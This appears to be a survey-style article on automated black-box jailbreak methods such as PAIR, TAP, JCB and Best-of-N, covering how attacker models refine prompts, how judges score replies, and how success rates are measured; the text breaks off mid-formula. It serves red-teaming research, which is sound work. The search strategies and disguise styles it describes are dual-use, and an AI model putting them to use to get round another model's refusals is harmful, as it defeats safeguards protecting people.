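# Automated black-box jailbreak methods: linear refinement, tree search, cross-behaviour reuse and modular composition

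## What an automated black-box jailbreak is

Developers train large language models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for working malware. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to answer such a request anyway. People wrote and revised the first jailbreaks by hand. Since about 2023, researchers have largely automated this work, often using a second language model to write the prompts. An automated black-box jailbreak method is a program that searches for these inputs and learns about the target model only from its text responses. Researchers use these programs for red teaming, which means testing a system by attacking it.

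### The formal definition

*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey and benchmark of jailbreak attacks and defences, defines a jailbreak in terms of a harmful request P that a safety-trained model M would normally refuse. The attacker applies a transformation T to the request to obtain a new prompt, P′ = T(P), and the model replies with R = M(P′). A judge, which is a binary function, then compares the reply with the request, and the jailbreak succeeds if Judge(R, P) = true.

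The judge takes the original request P as its second input because a transformation can change the wording so much that the new prompt no longer states what the attacker wants. If the prompt wraps the request in a story, a reply that merely continues the story fits the prompt but gives the attacker nothing. Practice varies, though. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method named PAIR, which gives the judge the rewritten prompt as context along with the reply.

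*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) states the same idea as a search problem: given a goal G, find any sequence of tokens P for which Judge(M(P), G) = true. (Tokens are the word fragments a language model reads and writes.) Automated methods differ mostly in how they produce the next P and what they keep from previous ones, neither of which the formula specifies.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give a broader definition in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They also count changes to the model's settings, such as its sampling temperature, and treat sending the request unaltered as a special case of a transformation. Resending an unaltered request can work because a model that samples its replies at random may refuse it once and answer it later.

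### Black-box and white-box access

In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send text to a model and read the text it returns. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines this as having no access to the model's parameters, gradients or internal states. Anyone who uses a commercial model through its programming interface has this kind of access. The attacker can still read refusals and adapt to them, and can practise on another model first. Some interfaces also return the probabilities of individual tokens. Attacks that need these probabilities are not black-box in the strict sense, and the JailbreakBench leaderboard lists them under a separate heading.

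White-box methods use the model's internals. The historical example is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. GCG leaves the harmful request unchanged and appends a 20-token suffix, which it tunes to raise the probability that the model's reply opens by agreeing to the request. At each of 500 steps, it uses the gradient of that objective at every suffix position to find promising replacement tokens, computes the exact objective for a batch of 512 single-token replacements, and keeps the best. This search requires access to the model's weights. Run on one behaviour at a time, GCG succeeded on 99% of 100 behaviours against the open model Vicuna-7B and on 56% against Llama-2-7B-Chat. Suffixes found on open models also sometimes worked on closed models, which were not used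 in the search. When the testers tried several suffixes per behaviour, at least one worked on 86.6% of behaviours for GPT-3.5, 46.9% for GPT-4 and 2.1% for Claude 2.

### Target model, attacker model and judge

A typical automated attack has three parts. The target model is the safety-trained model under test. The attacker model is a second language model that writes or rewrites candidate prompts. The judge decides whether the target's reply fulfils the harmful request. Researchers call each harmful request in a test set a behaviour.

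One attempt in PAIR shows how the parts connect. Let the behaviour be X.

1. The program gives X to the attacker model, which writes a candidate prompt and a short assessment of how the candidate improves on earlier ones.
2. The program sends the candidate to the target model. The target model receives nothing else, so it has no record of earlier attempts. Suppose that it refuses.
3. The judge receives the candidate and the refusal and returns 0.
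4. The program adds the candidate, the reply and the 0 to the attacker model's conversation, and the attacker model writes a new candidate with that history in view. Had the judge returned 1, the program would have stopped and kept the candidate.

Some methods don't use a separate model for each of the three roles. In one rewriting attack that Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, the target model also rewrites the prompts and checks its own replies for refusals. Methods that use fixed templates or random changes to the text need no attacker model.

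A judge is often used twice, first to steer the search and then to score the result. If the same judge is used both times, the search may find replies that the judge wrongly counts as successes. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found in *HarmBench* that several earlier papers had scored their methods on the same metric the methods optimised. JailbreakBench bars attacks submitted to its leaderboard from using its official judge during the search.

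### The test sets

Most studies draw their behaviours from one of three collections. The oldest, AdvBench, comes from the GCG paper, which describes 500 harmful instructions, though the version others use has 520. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that 24 of these, nearly 5%, ask for bomb-making instructions. An attack that does well on that topic therefore gets credit for it 24 times. Partly for this reason, some researchers use a subset of 50 with the near-duplicates removed.

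HarmBench has 510 behaviours, of which 400 are text and 110 involve images. The text behaviours comprise 200 "standard" behaviours, which are self-contained requests, 100 requests for copyrighted material, and 100 "contextual" behaviours, which come with background text. Many studies, including *Fair ASR*, use only the standard behaviours and so leave out some of the more worrying material. One of the HarmBench researchers spent ten minutes with a search engine on samples of 20 behaviours and could satisfy half of those from AdvBench but none of the contextual ones from HarmBench. Attacks also succeeded considerably more often on contextual behaviours than on the others.

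JailbreakBench is smaller, with 100 behaviours in ten categories. It overlaps with the other two sets, taking 18% of its behaviours from AdvBench and 27% from HarmBench and a related competition. It usefully adds 100 benign requests on matching topics, which show whether a model is robust or merely refuses everything. Llama-2, which appears very robust in many jailbreak tables, refused more than 60% of these benign requests in 2024, while Vicuna refused 9%.

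### Attack success rate

The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR). For black-box searches it usually means the share of behaviours for which the judge records at least one success:

ASR = (behaviours with at least one successful reply) / (all behaviours tested)

HarmBench defines the term differently, as the share of individual test prompts that succeed. If a method makes ten attempts at each of 100 behaviours and exactly one attempt per behaviour succeeds, the first definition gives 100% and HarmBench's gives 10%. Under the first definition, more attempts also give a method more chances to succeed, so careful studies report ASR@B, the rate when each behaviour is allowed at most B calls to the target model.

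Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the number of tokens the target model generates could shift the ASR by up to 30% when the judge looked for refusal phrases. Earlier papers had no standard length; HarmBench fixed it at 512 tokens.

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that an ASR estimates the probability that an attack succeeds by some ideal criterion, over some population of harmful requests and under stated conditions. Testers rarely have access to the ideal criterion, which might be an expert ruling on whether a reply breaks a company's policy. They use a judge instead, which is often a poor substitute. A judge can be perfectly precise and still be worthless, as it would be if it flagged every reply containing the word "hibiscus".

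### Three kinds of judge

The simplest judge searches the reply for refusal phrases from a fixed list and records a success if it finds none. It takes little compute and always gives the same verdict on the same reply, but it does not check whether the reply is relevant to the request.

A safety classifier is a model trained to label replies. HarmBench supplies one, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 13B. Its criterion is deliberately lenient, to measure the target model's willingness separately from its competence. For example, if the requested behaviour is writing a malicious program, an attempt counts as successful even if the program does not run.

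The remaining approach gives a general language model written scoring instructions. The best-known rubric is StrongREJECT, under which the judge model decides whether the reply is a refusal and rates it from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. Any refusal therefore scores 0, and so does a compliant reply with the lowest rating on both scales. A reply with 4 for specificity and 2 for convincingness scores exactly 0.5, which just misses the threshold that Nguyen and colleagues set for success.

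Chao and colleagues compared six judges for JailbreakBench on 300 prompt-reply pairs, 100 of them benign, using the majority vote of three human experts as the ground truth.

| Judge | Kind | Agreement with experts | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | refusal phrases | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard | safety classifier | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| HarmBench | safety classifier | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
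| Llama Guard 2 | safety classifier | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 | instructed language model | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | instructed language model | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

The phrase list wrongly counted nearly two thirds of the harmless cases as successful jailbreaks. Llama Guard missed most real jailbreaks. The HarmBench classifier's false positives came largely from the benign examples. On 1,361 replies that human raters had scored for StrongREJECT, the HarmBench classifier was almost unbiased, overstating harm by 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, while phrase matching overstated it by 0.484.

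False positives matter more in a long search than in a single test, because one flagged reply is usually enough to count an attack on a behaviour as successful. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies and its errors are independent, it has about a 64% chance of flagging at least one of 20 harmless replies. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) recommends collecting several flagged replies per behaviour before declaring success. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026), which tested small models, found that a reported attack success rate can depend more on the judge than on the attack, and that changing the judge can change how methods rank.

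### Why a reply without a refusal may be useless

Translation attacks show the problem most clearly. They put the request into a language that is rare in training data and translate the reply back into English. Nguyen and colleagues ran one on 50 AdvBench requests against each of three small open models, Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B. When any reply without a refusal phrase counted as a success, the attack succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%). A language model applying the StrongREJECT rubric counted only four successes (2.7%). The second figure is rough because nobody had validated that judge against human labels. However, the researchers also read the 50 final Vicuna replies and found that in 31 of them the model had simply translated the request back, treating the prompt as a translation exercise.

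A more general reason is that jailbreaks may make models less capable. Souly and colleagues tested this in two settings where the model's willingness to answer would not affect the result. They applied 37 jailbreaks to harmful requests for Dolphin, a model whose makers had removed its safety training, and to ordinary multiple-choice exam questions for GPT-4o. In both cases, the jailbreaks that best prevented refusals in safety-trained models tended to produce worse answers, though PAIR was among the few methods that still drew out useful replies.

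Whether an incompetent answer should count as a successful jailbreak depends on the purpose of the test. HarmBench's criterion is right for a developer who wants to know if refusal training holds, because a model that tries to comply has failed that test even if its answer is incompetent. Someone estimating how much real help an attacker would get needs something closer to StrongREJECT.

### Why developers and evaluators automate the search

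The usual argument for automation is scale. In early 2024, Mazeika and colleagues wrote in HarmBench that companies relied on manual red teaming, which cannot cover the range of unusual situations a widely used model will encounter. Writing jailbreaks by hand takes creativity and time, and Chao and colleagues point out that it also exposes people to large amounts of toxic text. Developers can rerun an automated attack on every new version of a model and use the prompts it finds to train better refusals.

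Chance is another reason. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2-7B-Chat the same 50 harmful requests 100 times each, without rewriting them, at a common default temperature. The ASR was 100% when scored by refusal phrases and 50% when scored by the rubric judge, although some of the replies were incoherent or off topic. A human tester who tried a request once and met a refusal would have missed the successes that came from repeating it.

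The black-box setting also suits evaluators outside the companies that develop the models. They can test a closed model without access to its weights, under the same conditions as a malicious customer with ordinary access.

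## Four families, told apart by what the search keeps

Nearly all automated black-box methods run the same loop. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) made use of this in *EasyJailbreak*, a software framework in which they rebuilt about a dozen published attacks from four kinds of interchangeable part. A mutator rewrites prompts, and a constraint discards rewrites that are bound to fail. An evaluator scores the target model's replies, and a selector picks the candidates to develop further. Adding a starting point and a memory gives the full loop:

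1. Choose a starting point, such as the bare request, a template or a stored description of a strategy.
2. Propose one or more candidates.
3. Filter the candidates, for example by dropping any that no longer ask for what the behaviour asks for.
4. Call the target model once with each remaining candidate.
5. Judge each reply.
6. Update what the search stores. Stop if the judge has recorded a success or the budget has run out; otherwise return to step 1 or 2.

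A method can skip steps. In the breakdown by Zhou and colleagues, PAIR has neither a selector nor a constraint, so every prompt its attacker model writes goes to the target. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduced TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), which has both. Only step 4 calls the target. TAP's filter is also a language model, so filtering reduces calls to the target but adds calls to the filter model.

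In symbols, each candidate p for a behaviour x comes from

p = propose_m(x, H, M)

where H is the record of earlier attempts on x, M is whatever the search has kept from other behaviours, and m is the module, or way of writing prompts, that produces the candidate. Methods differ in how many candidates they develop side by side, in what they put into H and M, and in how they settle on m. Each of these differences gives a question to ask about a method.

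### Four questions about a search

One distinction is how many candidates are alive at once, meaning that the search may still develop them. Candidates for the same behaviour count together only if they compete, so running several searches in parallel does not raise the number. PAIR by default runs 30 streams of at most three steps each, but each stream holds one live candidate and has no access to the other streams' scores. In TAP, a high-scoring candidate can displace a low-scoring one.

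The methods differ in how much they carry over from one attempt to the next on the same behaviour. PAIR carries over the whole history of the stream. JCB, which Gohil (2025) introduced in *Effective and Efficient Jailbreaks of Black-Box LLMs with Cross-Behavior Attacks*, is at the other extreme. A failed attempt in JCB changes nothing, and the next attempt on that behaviour starts with a fresh draw from a pool of templates.

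A method that reuses results across behaviours may carry over a finished prompt, a template, a described strategy or just a table of past success rates. According to *Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking* (2026), earlier systems mostly reused prompts, records of whole searches or loose context. Shuffling the order of the behaviours is a useful test for reuse, because the order can affect results beyond chance only if success on one behaviour changes the attack on the next. Templates written before the run do not count as reuse in this sense, because results from the attacks do not change them.

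Many methods keep some information from the search and discard the rest. *TRAP* (Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) describes a program that learns which of 164 attack strategies work on a given target. When it moves to a new behaviour, it resets the best score so far and the list of strategies already tried, but keeps its learned preferences. The strategies are organised in a tree, from broad approaches at the top to specific ones at the bottom. This tree stays the same throughout the run, whereas TAP grows a new tree of prompts for every behaviour, so TRAP's method is not a tree search.

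The last question is whether a method proposes candidates in a fixed way or uses a controller to choose how. A fixed procedure can still be elaborate, and an attacker model may try many different ideas within it. A controller selects, orders or weights at least two modules for each behaviour, and each module must be able to produce an attack on its own. LASH, from Nafi, Suya and colleagues (2026), blends the outputs of several complete attacks and tunes the weights for each request. A module can be hard to distinguish from a strategy that an attacker model only reads about, so some methods are borderline.

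### Definitions

Linear refinement requires that each stream have exactly one live candidate and that every new candidate build only on that stream's history. M is empty and m is fixed.

In tree search, at least two candidates for the same behaviour must compete, and the search uses a filter or a score to choose which to develop further. M is again empty, and m is fixed.

An attack is cross-behaviour only if the outcome of an attempt on one behaviour can change how the search attacks another. In the notation above, this means M is not empty and its contents come from the results of earlier attempts.

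A modular attack must have a controller that chooses, orders or weights at least two attack modules for a given behaviour, so m can vary.

| Family | Candidates alive at once | Passed on within a behaviour | Passed on between behaviours | Way of proposing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear refinement | one per stream | history of the stream | nothing | fixed |
| Tree search | several | histories and scores of the survivors | nothing | fixed |
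| Cross-behaviour | any number | anything, or nothing | prompts, templates, strategies or weights | fixed |
| Modular | any number | anything, or nothing | anything, or nothing | chosen by a controller |

A method can meet more than one of the last three conditions in the table, so this report labels it by the last one it meets. Competing candidates, reuse across behaviours and a controller can each be present or absent, which gives eight possible combinations. Linear refinement and tree search cover one combination each, cross-behaviour attacks cover two, and modular attacks cover the other four, so "modular" is the least informative label.

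These four families are a convenient way to arrange the literature, but researchers have not agreed on them as a standard. Nafi and colleagues put PAIR and TAP in the same group, while *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) classifies attacks by their search and, independently, by how the prompt disguises the request.

### Twelve target calls, spent four ways

Suppose there are three behaviours, X, Y and Z, and a total budget of 12 target calls, and that every family succeeds on X and Z and fails on Y. These outcomes are invented, and they are the same for every family so that the comparison covers only how the families use their calls and what they store.

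| Family | Calls on X | Calls on Y | Calls on Z | Kept at the end, besides the two working prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear refinement | 3 | 7 | 2 | nothing |
| Tree search | 4 | 4 | 4 | nothing |
| Cross-behaviour | 2 | 8 | 2 | three templates, with weights 1, 3 and 1 |
| Modular | 4 | 4 | 4 | nothing, unless the controller keeps its weights |

The linear search allows four calls per stream. It succeeds early on X and Z, leaving three calls unused. It uses these for a second stream on Y, which starts with an empty history, so the four earlier failures don't inform the new attempts.

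The tree search runs two rounds on each behaviour. In each round, the attacker model writes three candidates, the filter drops one, and the other two go to the target. The higher-scoring candidate becomes the parent of the next three. The search succeeds on both X and Z with the last call of the second round. Over the whole run, the attacker model writes 18 candidates, and 12 of them go to the target.

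The cross-behaviour search works like JCB. It starts with three templates, each with a weight of 1. For every call, it picks an unsolved behaviour at random and draws a template in proportion to the weights. On the third call, the second template succeeds on X, so its weight rises to 2 and its chance of being drawn next rises from one in three to one in two. On the sixth call, the same template succeeds on Z, and its weight rises to 3. Y is now the only unsolved behaviour, so all six remaining calls go to it.

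For each behaviour, the modular search uses one call to try each of three modules. The controller compares the scores and uses the fourth call on a blend that favours the best module, which differs between X and Z. If the controller started Z with the weights it had learned on X, the search would also meet the cross-behaviour condition.

The stored material matters only if more behaviours follow. On a fourth behaviour, the linear and tree searches would start from nothing, while the cross-behaviour search would draw its favoured template three times in five. This helps if the template suits the new request, but otherwise the search wastes more calls on it than it would with equal weights.

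### Whether the order is a ladder

Tree search includes linear refinement as a special case and improves on it, but the four families do not all build on one another this way. Mehrotra and colleagues point out that TAP becomes PAIR when pruning is switched off and the branching factor b, the number of new candidates TAP writes from each surviving one, is set to 1. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) describes TAP as a beam search, a standard algorithm that keeps only the best few partial solutions at each depth. In these terms, linear refinement is a beam search that keeps a single prompt.

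There is no similar step from tree search to cross-behaviour attacks. JCB never branches and has no attacker model in its loop, so no setting would turn it into TAP. A designer can add reuse across behaviours, or a controller, to either a single chain or a tree.

Several published methods combine these properties. AutoDAN-Turbo builds a library of strategies from its past attacks and retrieves those that previously overcame refusals similar to the target's latest reply. *AutoDAN-Reasoning* (Liu and Xiao, 2025) adds a beam search over combinations of strategies from that library. MAJIC (Qi, Shao and colleagues, 2025) puts a controller on a single chain, using a table of probabilities to choose the next disguise after each failure. *JailbreakSkill* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) ranks attack modules by their average score on earlier requests in the same risk category, with a bonus for modules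 it has seldom tried, so it has both a controller and reuse.

| Method | Competing candidates | Reuse across behaviours | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | no | no | no |
| TAP | yes | no | no |
| JCB | no | yes | no |
| AutoDAN-Reasoning | yes | yes | no |
| LASH | yes | no | yes |
| MAJIC | no | yes | yes |
| JailbreakSkill | no | yes | yes |
| TRAP | no | yes | yes |

Researchers who propose new attacks also tend to compare methods property by property. Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh use separate table columns for tree structure, learned policy and memory, and *REPRO* (2026) separates search strategy from how a method alters its prompts.

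MAJIC also shows that learning from other requests and updating during an attack can be separate design choices whose benefits depend on each other. Qi and colleagues first estimated the probabilities MAJIC uses to choose disguises by attacking a small local model with 50 other harmful requests, then updated them while attacking the real target. On GPT-4o in 2025, choosing disguises at random gave an ASR of 65.2%. Updating from a uniform start gave 70.3%, and using the learned probabilities without updates gave 76.5%. Doing both gave 95.7%, a gain of more than 30 percentage points, compared with about 16 for the two separate gains added together.

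The AutoDAN-Reasoning results are harder to interpret because beam search also makes more target calls. On HarmBench, a beam of eight raised the ASR from 67.8% to 81.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 21.2% to 33.7% for OpenAI's o4-mini. With a beam of two, a pool of five strategies and combinations of at most two, one turn takes 2 + (2 × 4) = 10 calls, while the original method makes one. Writing eight prompts per turn and keeping the best gave 79.4% on Llama-3.1-8B, so most of the gain there did not require searching over combinations. The same approach gave only 26.1% on o4-mini, where combining strategies seems to have mattered more.

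Tree search beat cross-behaviour attacks in an August 2026 comparison, so the families do not rank in order of increasing strength. He and colleagues gave every method up to 100 target calls on each HarmBench behaviour. Averaged over five target models, the tree-search method TAP had a success rate of 70.3%. Among the cross-behaviour methods, AutoDAN-Turbo reached 61.7%, barely more than PAIR at 60.8%, and GPTFuzzer, which mutates a shared pool of templates, reached 43.7%. AutoDAN-Turbo did especially badly on OpenAI's two open gpt-oss models. The researchers suggest that these models word their refusals so uniformly that the replies are of little use for searching AutoDAN-Turbo's library.

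That ranking isn't stable either. On GPT-4o, He and colleagues measured 85.0% for TAP and 72.5% for AutoDAN-Turbo, while a year earlier Qi and colleagues had measured 35.5% for TAP and 84.7% for AutoDAN-Turbo. Both teams used HarmBench, but with different behaviours, judges and numbers of calls. In the LASH tests, which capped every search at 160 target calls, PAIR reached 49% on Vicuna-7B, compared with 38% for AutoDAN-Turbo and 17% for TAP. On Llama-3-8B, TAP reached 68% and PAIR 18%, so the choice of target model can evidently matter more than the family.

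LASH averaged 74.5% over six targets, compared with 40.7% for TAP, the strongest baseline. This is the best evidence for ranking modular attacks first, but LASH used the same judge model to guide its search and score the results, which weakens that evidence.

The number of target calls doesn't rise steadily along the order either. Against GPT-4o, TAP averaged 16.2 calls per behaviour and PAIR 40.3, but against Claude 3 Opus, TAP averaged 116.2 and PAIR 55.0. Gohil reports that JCB used up to 94% fewer calls than competing methods. MAJIC averaged 13.1 calls on GPT-4o, compared with 52.9 for PAIR, but its figure excludes the preparatory attacks on the local model, which use computing time but no target calls.

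## Linear refinement: one candidate improved step by step

PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) is the standard example of linear refinement. Chao and colleagues first posted it in October 2023, and researchers still use it. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (November 2026) describes an experiment in which the attack prompts failed as first written, so the researchers refined them with PAIR. They chose it as a method of moderate strength that fits on a single 48 GB graphics card.

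### How PAIR refines a prompt

In symbols, one step of PAIR's loop is

P ~ A(C), R ~ T(P), S = Judge(P, R)

where A is the attacker model, C the stream's history, P the candidate, T the target model, R its reply and S the judge's score. The tilde means that the text on the left is a random sample from the model on the right. Each failed attempt lengthens C, so in a very long stream the program drops the oldest turns, because the attacker model can only read so much text at once.

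Chao and colleagues sampled from the attacker model at temperature 1, so the same history can produce different candidates. They ran the target models at temperature 0, which makes replies nearly repeatable. Differences in results therefore come almost entirely from differences in the candidates.

The attacker model's system prompt asks for a written assessment with each candidate and includes examples. It comes in three versions, based on role-play, logical argument and appeals to authority. *All in How You Ask for It* (2024), which proposes a simpler attack, criticises these prompts as highly complex, but some of the complexity does seem to help. With Vicuna-13B as the target, removing the examples lowered the ASR from 93% to 76%. Removing the written assessment lowered it only to 87%. This is weak evidence that the assessment helps, because the default settings that gave 93% in this comparison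 gave 88% in the main results.

### Streams, depth and restarts

PAIR runs N streams, each to a maximum depth of K candidates. With the defaults of N = 30 and K = 3, it makes at most 90 target calls per behaviour.

These defaults favour new starts over long refinement. Chao and colleagues tried depths of up to 12 and found that a stream was most likely to succeed on its first or second call, with diminishing returns after that. At depths above 50, performance fell because the attacker model got stuck in a loop.

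The value of restarting follows from a short calculation. If one stream succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and N independent streams all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. At least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each of N = 20 independent restarts succeeds with probability p = 0.1, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 0.88. With PAIR's 30 streams it is about 0.96. A weak attack can therefore reach a high ASR through restarts alone.

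The formula holds for a single behaviour if the streams don't affect one another. It often fails when p is an average over many behaviours. Suppose that half the behaviours have p = 0.2 and the rest can't be jailbroken at all. The average is still 0.1, but 20 streams now succeed on only about 49% of behaviours, because restarts can't help with the other half. Streams can also affect one another, for example if a provider suspends the account after a run of suspicious requests.

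*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) provides data to check the formula. It ran PAIR on 100 HarmBench behaviours with one stream for each of the three instruction styles. With one call each, the styles succeeded on 19%, 17% and 24% of behaviours against Mistral-7B. If the outcomes were independent and all behaviours equally hard, at least one style would succeed on 1 − (0.81 × 0.83 × 0.76), or 49%, of behaviours. The observed figure was 48%. With three calls each, the same calculation predicts 93%, and the observed figure was 88%.

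So independence was a good approximation on this weak target, though less so at greater depth. Maple and colleagues infer from the gain from combining styles that the styles are complementary, each succeeding on behaviours where the others fail. That may be true, but three equally good styles that succeeded on different behaviours by chance would have produced much the same gain.

### PAIR's original results

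The main results come from the July 2024 version of the paper, which used the 100 JailbreakBench behaviours and Mixtral 8x7B as the attacker model. The last column gives results on 50 AdvBench behaviours, with Vicuna-13B as the attacker model. All the target models are now far behind the strongest models.

| Target | ASR, JailbreakBench | Target calls per success, JailbreakBench | ASR, AdvBench subset |
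|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 88% | 10.0 | 100% |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 23.5 | 72% |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 33.0 | 60% |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 | 62% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 4% | 56.0 | 10% |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3% | 13.7 | 6% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | none | 6% |

On Vicuna, a successful search took 34 seconds on average and cost about 3 US cents. GCG, the white-box method, took 1.8 hours and about 256,000 queries per behaviour, and had a 56% success rate.

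The figures for calls per success leave out the behaviours on which PAIR failed. If each failure took all 90 calls, PAIR used about 22 calls per success on Vicuna and about 121 on GPT-4. The success rates, however, may be too low. Chao and colleagues used Llama Guard as the judge because it rarely flagged harmless replies, but in their test it missed 47% of real jailbreaks.

The best instruction style depends on the models involved. Role-play produced 82 of the 88 jailbreaks on Vicuna, and appeals to authority were typically the least effective style. However, Maple and colleagues, who used Llama-3.1-8B as the attacker model, found that appeals to authority worked best on both of their targets.

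### Best-of-N: the same search without memory

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) introduced Best-of-N sampling, an attack that randomly changes the letters and capitals of a request, keeps it readable, and sends one variation after another until the judge records a success. Unlike PAIR, it doesn't use replies to guide the next attempt, so it amounts to PAIR with a depth of one and a random number generator in place of the attacker model.

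Hughes and colleagues tested Best-of-N jailbreaking on 159 HarmBench requests and checked every flagged reply by hand. With 10,000 attempts per request, the attack success rate was 89% on GPT-4o, 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. With 100 attempts, it was 50% on GPT-4o and 41% on Claude. A single unaltered request succeeded 0.6% of the time on Claude and never on Gemini.

At 500 attempts, varying the request gave 3.5 to 22 times the ASR of resending it unaltered, depending on which of these three models was the target. Best-of-N also worked at temperature 0, although its ASR on Gemini fell by 27.7 percentage points. But the successful prompts often worked by chance. When Hughes and colleagues sent them again at temperature 1, they worked 46% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 24% on GPT-4o and 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

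Because no information passes between attempts, the restart formula describes Best-of-N on a single request almost exactly. Averaging over requests is again difficult because p varies between them. Hughes and colleagues found that models mostly agreed on which requests were hard, with rank correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8, so a test set mixes high and low values of p. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) accounts for this variation by fitting a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to the success probabilities of different requests. Under this model, the share of requests with no successful attempt after N tries falls roughly as a fixed power of N. The method can predict the ASR at large N from a small sample, and it shows that two attacks can swap ranks as N grows.

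*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes the fixed power. In tests on five open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, the rate of decline changed with N, the number of variations. Biroli also separates N from M, the number of replies sampled for each variation. Some variations are much easier for the target model to refuse than others, and all M replies to one variation share its difficulty, so twenty replies to one variation are not the same as one reply to each of twenty variations. Biroli says this statistical model does not cover PAIR, where each attempt depends on the last.

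### What feedback adds

Comparing a second step in the same stream with a fresh start by the same attacker model is a better test of feedback than comparing PAIR with Best-of-N, because PAIR also has a language model writing its prompts. The single-stream tests by Maple and colleagues give results for the second step, and the restart formula estimates the result of a fresh start. The observed figures below are averages over the three instruction styles.

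| Target | Calls | Observed with refinement | Predicted for fresh starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 20% | 20% |
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 40% | 36% |
| Mistral-7B | 3 | 59% | 49% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1 | 31% | 31% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2 | 57% | 53% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 3 | 67% | 68% |

Feedback seems to have added about ten percentage points by the third call on Mistral-7B, but nothing detectable with the formula on Qwen3-0.6B. The true benefit is probably somewhat larger on both, since the formula overstates what fresh starts achieve when some behaviours are harder than others. Still, most of the rise from one call to three would have come from retrying without feedback. Both targets are small and weakly defended, so feedback may matter more on models that are rarely jailbroken on the first attempt.

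### Getting stuck, drifting and learning nothing from refusals

If the attacker model in a single chain repeats a poor approach, every later candidate is generated from a history full of it, and PAIR's only remedy is to start another stream. Restarts don't fully solve the problem. When Mehrotra and colleagues removed branching from TAP and ran the resulting chain 40 times per behaviour, its success rate on GPT-4-Turbo was 48%, compared with 84% for the full method.

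A chain can also drift away from the request. Mehrotra and colleagues call a candidate off-topic if it no longer asks for the same information as the original behaviour. In their example, the behaviour is cutting down a stop sign, and an off-topic candidate asks how to fix a fallen one. The target answers, but the answer is useless to the attacker. Without a filter, PAIR uses a target call on every such candidate. Its judge may also miss some of them, because Llama Guard checks whether a reply is unsafe, not whether it delivers what the attacker wanted. A candidate that drifts to a different harmful topic could therefore count as a success.

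Another problem arises when the target refuses every candidate in the same words and the judge gives each one a 0, because the attacker model then has no information about which candidates came closer to succeeding. Results from He and colleagues at 100 target calls fit this explanation. On OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, whose refusals are highly uniform, PAIR reached 41.0% and 30.5%, while Best-of-N, which doesn't use replies to revise its prompts, reached 92.0% and 71.0%. On GPT-4o, PAIR led 78.5% to 54.5%. The explanation remains untested, since the models differ in many other ways.

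Feedback helps only if the attacker model can and will act on it. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026) found that a target model can accurately diagnose why an attack on it failed, yet refuse to turn the diagnosis into a stronger attack. Chao and colleagues had seen something similar in PAIR, where GPT-3.5 was the worst of their three attacker models. Its ASR against Vicuna was 69%, compared with 78% when Vicuna was the attacker and 88% when Mixtral was. They suspected that GPT-3.5 did worse because of its safety training and its trouble keeping to the required output format.

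In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) removed the first of these obstacles, attacker refusals, by fine-tuning their attacker models. They then ran PAIR and three other attacks on more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. Attack success rose almost linearly with the attacker model's score on a general knowledge and reasoning test, and dropped sharply once the target scored higher than the attacker. The choice of judge inside the loop made no difference when each attack had many attempts. On this evidence, a developer who tests a new model with an old attacker model will overestimate the new model's robustness.

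### JSB: a judge that explains the failure

In October 2026, Tan, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnose Before You Refine*, tried to make the feedback itself more informative. Their method, JSB (Jev-Guided Strategy Bandit), uses a judge called Jev that assigns probabilities to fixed answers instead of writing text. In one call, Jev sorts the reply into one of seven categories, such as refusing, answering a harmless version of the question, or complying. It also rates how relevant, specific and complete the reply is. The overall score is

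m = P(engage) × specificity

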